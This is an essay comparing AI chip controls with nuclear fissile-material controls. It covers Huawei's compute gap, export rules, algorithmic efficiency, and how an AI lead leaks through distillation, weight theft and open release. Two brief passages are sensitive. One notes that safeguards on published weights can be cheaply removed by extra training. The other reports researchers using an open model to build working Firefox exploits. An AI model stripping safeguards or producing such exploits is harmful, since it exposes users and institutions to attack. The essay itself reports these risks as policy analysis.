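The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, averaging about 80% uranium-235. If the tails still held 0.3% uranium-235, each kilogram of product needed (80 − 0.3)/(0.71 − 0.3), or about 194 kilograms of natural uranium, and the whole bomb needed about 12.4 tonnes. With 0.5% left in the tails, the bomb would have needed about 24 tonnes. Even with none left, it would have needed about 7 tonnes.

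Twenty-four tonnes of uranium metal would fit in a box little more than a metre on each side. Obtaining ore was therefore a smaller problem, although Groves did try to buy up the world's supply. The main obstacle was separating the isotopes. By July 1945, three enormous plants had worked for more than a year and produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb of this type.

Fissile material is hard to make, but fairly easy to track. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, audit a nuclear plant much as an accountant audits a warehouse. The opening stock, plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. The agency also uses a threshold called a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. According to *Superintelligence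 Strategy*, exporting countries also coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, measure shipments before and after transit, and tell each other about suspicious buyers.

Counting fissile material has never been foolproof. Gas centrifuges, which later replaced the methods used at Oak Ridge, use about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion did and fit into much smaller buildings, which made secret plants easier to hide. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but that is far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, partly because fissile material is hard to make.

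### Chips and the machines that make them

Klyman and Piliero compare enriched uranium to advanced AI chips. The chips are made mostly of silicon, which is far more common than uranium, but as with uranium, the scarcity comes from the processing. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue against the nuclear comparison but acknowledge how few companies do this processing. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The best of these machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows much finer lines than older machines can print. No other company sells them, and the Dutch government has not let ASML ship any to China.

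China has money, engineers and electricity but lacks these machines, so its leading designer of AI chips, Huawei, has to use manufacturing processes that are several years old. Epoch AI reports that Huawei hopes to make up for this by stacking circuits on top of one another, but that its first AI chip of this kind will not arrive until 2030.

Estimates of how far Huawei lags behind Nvidia vary widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of two hundredfold or more. On either estimate, China cannot supply itself with enough AI chips. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because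 it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Imported chips would greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, an older model, would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. Chinese developers also prefer Nvidia's chips because of their software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Developers can still train on these chips when they have to, but it takes more work.

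### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China and illustrates the gap more concretely. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's computing power from satellite photographs and public records.

The estimate started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much computing a building can hold. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In some photographs, spinning fans had left coloured smears, which meant the buildings were in use. Three of the four appeared to be running.

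Cottier and Bye then estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the racks held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100. By this estimate, the whole site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. At the top of the confidence interval, it would have only about 12%. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. These figures may overstate Huawei's usable computing power because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, an H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed and doesn't account for Huawei's weaker software.

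### Memory and electricity

A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so AI chips are placed beside stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. The supply of this memory is currently Huawei's tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total output of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The 2026 figure is close to the Council's but far from Somala and Bye's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

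Ordinary memory is also in short supply for all buyers. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a December forecast by the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and NAND, which stores files. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first, and the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028.

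So far the memory shortage has mostly affected phone buyers. IDC expects phone shipments to drop to 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012, and shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million. AI companies can still get memory because they can outbid the makers of cheap phones. Shortages of this kind make AI more expensive but don't prevent it. Groves faced a more severe shortage in 1943, when he couldn't buy enriched uranium at any price because nobody had any to sell.

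China's advantage is electricity. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast power-building programme that could help China narrow the gap with the US. But electricity can only partly make up for a lack of good chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by early 2028 the site's power use will roughly double, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while its computing power will grow by only about 74%.

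The buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from first shell to full operation, about as long as Oak Ridge's largest plant took in wartime. A rival that decides today to match Colossus 2 would therefore have to wait until about 2028, even with unlimited chips, unless it already had buildings under way.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a third country. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of doing this. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot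 did not respond to requests for comment.

A new rule from the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that anyone in the world who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

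"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, which is less than 1% of Horinger. Data centres that operate as a single facility count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked buildings.

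Early reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese AI developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to go a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with a model of about 3 trillion weights, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The new rule could delay that release into 2027. These reports rely on unnamed sources and came only a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot might not lose all its access. Still, the length of the delay Moonshot expects suggests that chips are hard to replace.

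Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion weights and claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, better design has partly made up for Z.AI's shortage of chips, and has done so to a greater extent than it could have made up for a bomb-maker's shortage of fissile material.

### How chips differ from uranium

Less than one of the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in Little Boy underwent fission, and the explosion scattered the rest. By contrast, a cluster of chips that finishes one training run can start another the next day, or spend the next few years answering customers' questions.

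Chips can be reused, so an owner who has few can run them for longer. A thousand chips running for a thousand days can do as much arithmetic as ten thousand running for a hundred. Waiting can't make up for having too little fissile material, because the chain reaction dies out below a certain mass. An inspector who weighs a country's enriched uranium can therefore put an upper limit on the number of bombs it could make. To set a similar limit for AI, the inspector would need to know how many chips the country has, how long they have been running, and what they have been used for.

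It is hard to find out what AI chips have been used for because they have so many uses. Uranium enriched to 4% is normally fuel for a power station, and uranium enriched to 80% has few peaceful uses, so an inspector can learn a good deal about a plant from a sample of its uranium. An AI chip looks the same whether it is recommending films or training a model to break into computers. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without more information, and calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the rules that require banks to check who their clients are. Because chips have so many uses, controls on them also do more harm to ordinary businesses than uranium controls do, and those businesses then complain to their governments or turn to smugglers.

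The most important difference is that the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Bomb designers also learned to use less fissile material, and Fat Man needed only about six kilograms of plutonium, but physics sets a minimum for a bomb. Nobody knows where the minimum for AI is, if there is one. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that today's data centres are far above it.

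### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields. Researchers multiply it by the amount of physical compute to get what they call effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If someone finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Anyone who knows the new method can then do with one chip the training that used to take two.

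*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models built between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is wide, from about 5 to 14 months. The data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering, so the current rate may well be different.

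Colossus 2 has 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Cutting the compute needed to train a model to a fourteenth takes about 3.8 halvings, or 30 months at eight months per halving. So by the middle of 2029, Horinger could train a model as good as one Colossus 2 could train today, in the same number of days and with no extra chips.

| Time for the compute requirement to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for Horinger to match what Colossus 2 can do today |
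|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 19 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 30 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 53 months |

The example assumes that Huawei learns of the new methods and uses the whole site for one training run. Chips also get cheaper. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $40 million in 30 months.

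But Colossus 2 would benefit from the same methods. Its effective compute in 2029 would also be 14 times what it is now, so it would still be 14 times ahead of Horinger. Better algorithms alone don't narrow the gap between a large cluster and a small one, because they help everyone who has them.

Compute is severely scarce at the frontier of AI, where whoever has the most chips has a large advantage that better methods do not remove. For any fixed level of capability, the scarcity fades within a few years. The claim that AI is not limited by material scarcity is therefore wrong about the most advanced systems, though it is increasingly accurate for the rest. Fissile material has remained a limit even for old weapon designs. Eighty years after Hiroshima, a country that wants a bomb like the one used there still needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

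Computing power may remain a limit for small developers for longer than the eight-month figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help more in larger training runs. A group with a few hundred chips would therefore benefit less than OpenAI.

Running a model takes computing power too. A country that can train a good model but has few chips can run only a few copies of it, or let each copy think only briefly. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that there are many tasks a model can do only if it has enough computing power to think them through. They propose a measure called National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Chips for running models could remain scarce for a long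 time, because people usually find more work for AI when they can get more of it done.

Pruet and colleagues also describe two possible worlds. In one, the important capabilities require far more compute than anyone has yet used, so only the United States and perhaps China can reach them. In the other, the barriers are so low that small groups could develop dangerous military capabilities. They present these as alternatives, and which one holds depends on facts about AI that nobody yet knows. But if efficiency keeps rising, a capability that only those countries can reach at first could later be developed by small groups.

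### Should governments treat chips like uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that both require a difficult industrial process to make, and that more compute produces a more capable model much as more fissile material produces a larger explosion. To support the link between compute and capability, it cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on models and their scores on standard tests. Chips are also easier to restrict than ideas or data because they are physical objects that officials can find and count.

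The proposed system resembles the accounting used for nuclear material. A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Worn-out chips would go through supervised disposal so that nobody could report chips as scrapped and then secretly sell them.

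Chips would also allow some controls that uranium does not. A chip can estimate its location by timing signals from several known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country, so the chip could shut down if it were in the wrong one. The manufacturer could also design the chip to stop working unless its permission is regularly renewed, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. A smuggler with thousands of chips might then be unable to join them into a large cluster. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that none of these controls would be perfectly secure, and treats them as a supplement to inspections.

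The proposal is weakest against its main targets, terrorists and small rogue states. A terrorist group needs only a model good enough to help with, say, a biological weapon. That level of capability is fixed, so the compute required to reach it falls every year. If a developer has already published the weights of such a model, the group needs only enough chips to run it. Chip controls work much better against those who want to stay at the frontier, such as China, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that China will copy the controls for its own reasons. It compares this with the US programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

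Even if a dangerous capability becomes cheap in three years, controls on computing power can still help, because three years is long enough to fix a lot of software and develop some vaccines. The controls also limit how many copies of a model a group can run. But on this view their purpose is to delay the spread of a capability, whereas controls on fissile material are meant to prevent it indefinitely.

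#### Horowitz and Kahn's case against

Horowitz and Kahn think the framework is a mistake. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the industry's current concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, which export controls increase.

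Horowitz and Kahn wrote this in June 2025. If Kratsios is right about the GB300 servers, that case supports what they said about smuggling. The rest of their argument looks weaker now than it did then. They gave no date by which China would catch up, but Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to do so by 2030. They also suggested that chips might stop mattering if ever-larger training runs no longer produced rapid breakthroughs. So far the breakthroughs have continued, and companies have bought more chips than ever.

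They also contrast AI with nuclear technology's dependence on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". That contrast is not quite right, because uranium ore is widespread and the bottleneck has always been the industrial plant, which makes a centrifuge hall much like a TSMC factory. Leaks don't distinguish the two technologies either, since nuclear technology has also leaked, as the nine nuclear-armed states show.

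Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. They compare AI to engines or electricity, whose value depends on how good they are and how much of them a state has. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a reason to avoid nuclear-style controls, but it can equally be a reason to think leaky controls are worthwhile. Nuclear controls have to be almost perfect because a single bomb matters so much, whereas a country that smuggles in 5% of the chips it wants gets only about 5% of the computing power. Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception, a superintelligence that gives whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. Even then, a country with far fewer chips would probably not be first.

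Their argument about the generality of AI is harder to answer. They think that open-weight models a little behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, most criminals and the core work of armies. If so, there is no longer a small set of companies or chips to control. This is the fixed-level argument again, and it is probably right for those uses. They would prefer to regulate AI through standards and bodies that govern particular uses, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines and the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aircraft. Such bodies would deal with how people use AI, so they could work alongside chip controls, which affect who can build the most powerful models.

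Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, and they think the important question is how to use that time. The November rule shows how quickly it can run out. The rule sets its limit at a fixed amount of hardware, about 760 H100s. If the computing power needed for a given task halves every eight months, a Chinese developer could do with 95 H100s in two years what takes 760 today, and with 12 in four years. Officials could leave the limit where it is, or even raise it, if their aim is to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, because the frontier will have moved on. But to keep those companies from doing what 760 chips can do today, the government would have to require a license for as few as 12 H100s, about one and a half servers, by the end of 2030.

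## How quickly a lead leaks or is copied

A follower that is short of chips, as China is, can still narrow the gap by learning what the leader already knows. The United States lost its atomic lead partly in this way. In 1945 it had the only atomic bombs and had kept nearly all the work behind them secret. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, though that summer the CIA had still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

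### What spies saved the Soviet Union

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes an early success of secrecy. Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite slows neutrons well enough to keep a reactor going. German physicists had rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement. They never discovered the mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Luck also played a part, because Soviet scientists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940 and no German seems to have noticed.

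Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that the names of prominent Americans had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who was private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, about two months after the committee had finished it. The most valuable information arrived in March 1943, when Soviet scientists learned that the Americans and British were building reactors that ran on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. The Soviets had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had only considered mixing the uranium evenly with the material that slows the neutrons. Once they knew natural uranium could work, they found the right arrangement almost at once. In the autumn of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist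 at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied the details of Fat Man, the American implosion bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it.

By then the US government had published a good deal itself. The Smyth Report, its official account of the project, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Groves had commissioned it because the scientists would soon go home and talk, and he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could be imprisoned for revealing. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. The Soviets already knew most of it. Their best clue came by accident, when the second edition dropped a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can stall a reactor. Soviet readers who compared the two editions line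 by line realised that the missing sentence mattered.

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed a bigger secret, that a bomb could work at all. Until then, any government that paid for a full programme risked getting nothing for its money. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than August 1945. That is a modest saving for some 10,000 pages of secrets. Stolen documents could steer engineers away from dead ends and replace some of the scientific work, but that work was a small part of the cost of a bomb. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. It had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943. The head of its programme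 thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, so the captured uranium may have saved at least half as much time as the spying.

Britain's case also suggests that access to the research was not enough to copy the bomb quickly. British scientists, including Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos with official permission, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. It decided to build one only in 1947, and it had less money than the Soviet Union was willing to spend.

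### Ord's inference for AI

The key ideas took between about two months and two years to reach the Soviets. Ord expects that an AI lab with security as good as Los Alamos's would leak at a similar rate, and that a company in peacetime might find secrets much harder to keep. He uses this to argue against building very powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it arrives. Rivals would be so close behind, he says, that the leader would have almost no time for safety, so safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the development work.

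Ord considers the objection that the Soviet success was a fluke, since no other country spied nearly as well and the Soviets could recruit from a generation of idealistic communists. He grants that the objection has some merit, but suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism did.

Ord's argument also overlooks construction time. The ideas reached the Soviet Union within two years, but its bomb came four years after the American one because the country had so much to build. Once its plants were running, the Soviet Union followed much faster. The United States tested a fusion device in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one nine months later, although most of the energy in the Soviet test came from fission. Ord's warning therefore applies better to rivals that already have large clusters of chips, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, than to a Chinese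 company that has to wait for hardware.

Tighter secrecy would also have drawbacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

### How an AI lead escapes

| Route | What the follower gets | What it must still supply | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
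|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | A method, and evidence that it works | Engineers, data, chips and a training run | The Smyth Report |
| Staff who move | Unpublished methods, and knowledge of what failed | Data, chips and a training run | British scientists going home from Los Alamos |
| Distillation | Examples of the leader's abilities | A strong model of its own, and chips to train it further | None |
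| Theft of weights | The finished model | Chips to run it, and the methods for the next one | A stolen bomb, if the thief could duplicate it |
| Deliberate release | The finished model, legally | Chips to run it | None |

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In 2019 OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 first and withheld the full model because, it later told a US agency, it worried that people might use GPT-2 to write phishing emails. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reports that within six months five organisations had told OpenAI they had replicated it. The method was public and GPT-2 needed little compute, so followers had little left to supply themselves.

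Companies now publish less, but a product can reveal what is possible, as Hiroshima did. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and explained little about how it trained them. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was about as capable.

Employees who move between companies take unpublished knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Both companies are based in California, which does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, could threaten his scientists with prosecution, but AI researchers commit no crime by changing jobs.

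#### Distillation

Distillation, or training on the leader's answers, saves a follower the most work late in training, when its model would otherwise have to find good solutions by trial and error. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into one near the frontier. It also says Chinese developers have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own, without which the copied answers would be of little use.

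A follower needs access to the leader's model to copy its answers, so it cannot start until the leader offers the model to customers. Copying also tends to help a follower catch up at best, and it needs its own methods to get ahead.

The saving could still be large. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Z.AI's models trail the best American ones by months. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Z.AI's performance is due to distillation and how much to good engineering.

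#### Stolen weights

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model is 2.8 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in a little over six hours. Everything the Soviet spies sent to Moscow comes to about 30 megabytes, at roughly 3,000 characters a page, which is about a hundred-thousandth of the model's size.

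The Soviet papers were instructions, though, and the Soviet Union needed years of construction to follow them. A stolen model is already finished, so a thief with enough chips could use it the same day. The thief would not get the training data or the methods, and would fall behind again when the leader released its next model. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rests largely on the danger of theft.

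In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public file-sharing network, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. A government that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, so the number of such thefts is unknown.

### Public release

Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article critical of the nuclear analogy, which argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The United States released knowledge in the Smyth Report and later exported research reactors, but no government has offered working bombs to the public.

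"Public release" can mean selling access to a model over the internet or publishing its weights. A company that sells access keeps the weights on its own computers and can watch for misuse and cut off customers. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards with some extra training. Klyman and Piliero point out that other governments can usually notice when a country ships reactors, fuel or centrifuges abroad, whereas very little can stop the spread of an openly released model. The *Foreign Affairs* argument applies to both kinds of release but is much stronger for published weights.

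Most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies that are behind. Ord notes that the Soviet atomic programme operated in Moscow with far less secrecy than Los Alamos, perhaps because a country that is behind has less to lose from spies. When a visiting physicist got lost and asked some children the way to the laboratory, one told him, "It's over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb." Similarly, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights gives away less than OpenAI would, and it gains users.

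But its release reaches everyone, including countries and criminals that could never have trained such a model. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. They gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

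There are also good reasons to publish weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, say that openness brings in startups and allows independent oversight, but also lets adversaries skip years of work and billions of dollars in spending. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used one of Z.AI's to help defend itself during a breach. He argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who answers that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Papadatos has the stronger argument for institutions that are slow to update their software. The White House's voluntary safety reviews reportedly do not cover open models, even though nobody can withdraw these models after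 release.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was, on average, four months behind the best model in the world between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical near-tie as catching up, which makes the gap smaller. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap was six months.

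For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the stricter test. The gap then grew daily until a better open model appeared.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have made similar comparisons using Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

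| Comparison | Gap | Source | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months | Epoch AI | October 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber tasks | 4–7 months | AISI | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched, overall | About 6 months | CAISI | June 2026 |
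| Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 |

The Chinese figure is the oldest, but it can be updated using the first row. The best open-weight models in spring 2026 were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so by the same method China was at most four to six months behind. The gap between open and closed models has not followed a steady trend. Epoch AI measured a gap of three months from 2023 to October 2025, a little less than in 2026, whereas AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from six to ten months.

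Some reports describe China as having almost caught up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the performance gap at 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. A small percentage gap can still amount to several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the best open and closed models were 8 points apart, or about 5% of the leader's score. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months.

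Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported for it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones. Epoch AI's estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

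### Models that nobody outside has seen

These measurements all leave out models that companies have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the real gap is seven months. Followers can hold models back too, but a company that attracts users by publishing its models' weights has less reason to wait.

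Holding a model back from release also stops followers from distilling it, while the lab's own researchers can still use it. It doesn't stop staff from leaving with what they know, and it makes the weights more valuable to steal. The lab earns no money from customers for the model while it waits, which matters to companies that are losing money.

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how much the leader can do in that time, and AI may greatly increase that amount by speeding up AI research. At 14 points a year, a six-month lead is 7 points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

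Now suppose the leader's AI starts making research go ten times faster. The follower's AI will reach that level six months later. In those six months the leader gains 70 points and the follower gains 7, so the gap grows from 7 points to 70. If the follower then speeds up just as much, the gap stays at 70. The follower is still six months behind, but that lag now equals five years of progress at the old pace. The original GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, so 70 points is more than twice the difference between them.

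| | Normal pace | Ten times faster, same delay | Ten times faster, shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's progress in a year | 14 points | 140 points | 140 points |
| Time the follower is behind | 6 months | 6 months | 18 days |
| Gap in capability | 7 points | 70 points | 7 points |

The last column shows the case where copying speeds up along with research. That could happen if the follower lags mainly because it has to repeat the leader's research, and it can also get an AI that does this ten times faster. It is less likely if the follower is waiting for chips, for the leader to release a model, or for an employee to change jobs. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Epoch AI's index may not mean much this far beyond the scores measured to date.

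A faster pace would also change Ord's argument about safety. A leader that paused for its six-month lead to work on safety could do five years' worth of safety research, but only if AI sped up that work as much as the rest and the leader kept its weights secure. A thief who copied the weights at the end of those six months would erase its 70-point lead in an afternoon.

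## The argument that AI speeds up all other technologies

The value of a six-month lead depends on whether AI can make research several times faster, both in AI itself and in fields such as materials, medicine and undersea sensing. Economists were studying inventions that lead to further inventions long before language models existed, and people making the argument about AI use their terms and mathematics.

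### General-purpose technologies and methods of inventing

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) asked why a few technologies, such as the steam engine, seem to drive economic growth for a whole era. These general-purpose technologies are widely used and keep improving, and each improvement gives the industries that use them more reason to develop their own inventions.

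Their clearest example is the electric motor, which went from less than 5% of the installed horsepower in the United States around 1900 to more than 80% in 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. In a steam-driven factory, the machines had to stand where belts and shafts from the engine could reach them. Once each machine had its own motor, the owner could arrange the floor to suit the work. But engineers in each industry still had to work out how to use the motor and redesign their factories around it.

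A different idea comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders could use the same crossing technique repeatedly to produce better varieties for particular places. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) adds the examples of optical lenses, which gave scientists the microscope and the telescope, and the university, a way of organising research. Some methods of inventing are narrow. The OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, changed biomedical research but is of no use in aerospace engineering.

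Most inventions raise productivity growth only until everyone who wants them has them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that general-purpose technologies and methods of inventing have much longer-lasting effects. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, could be both, and they compare it with digital computing.

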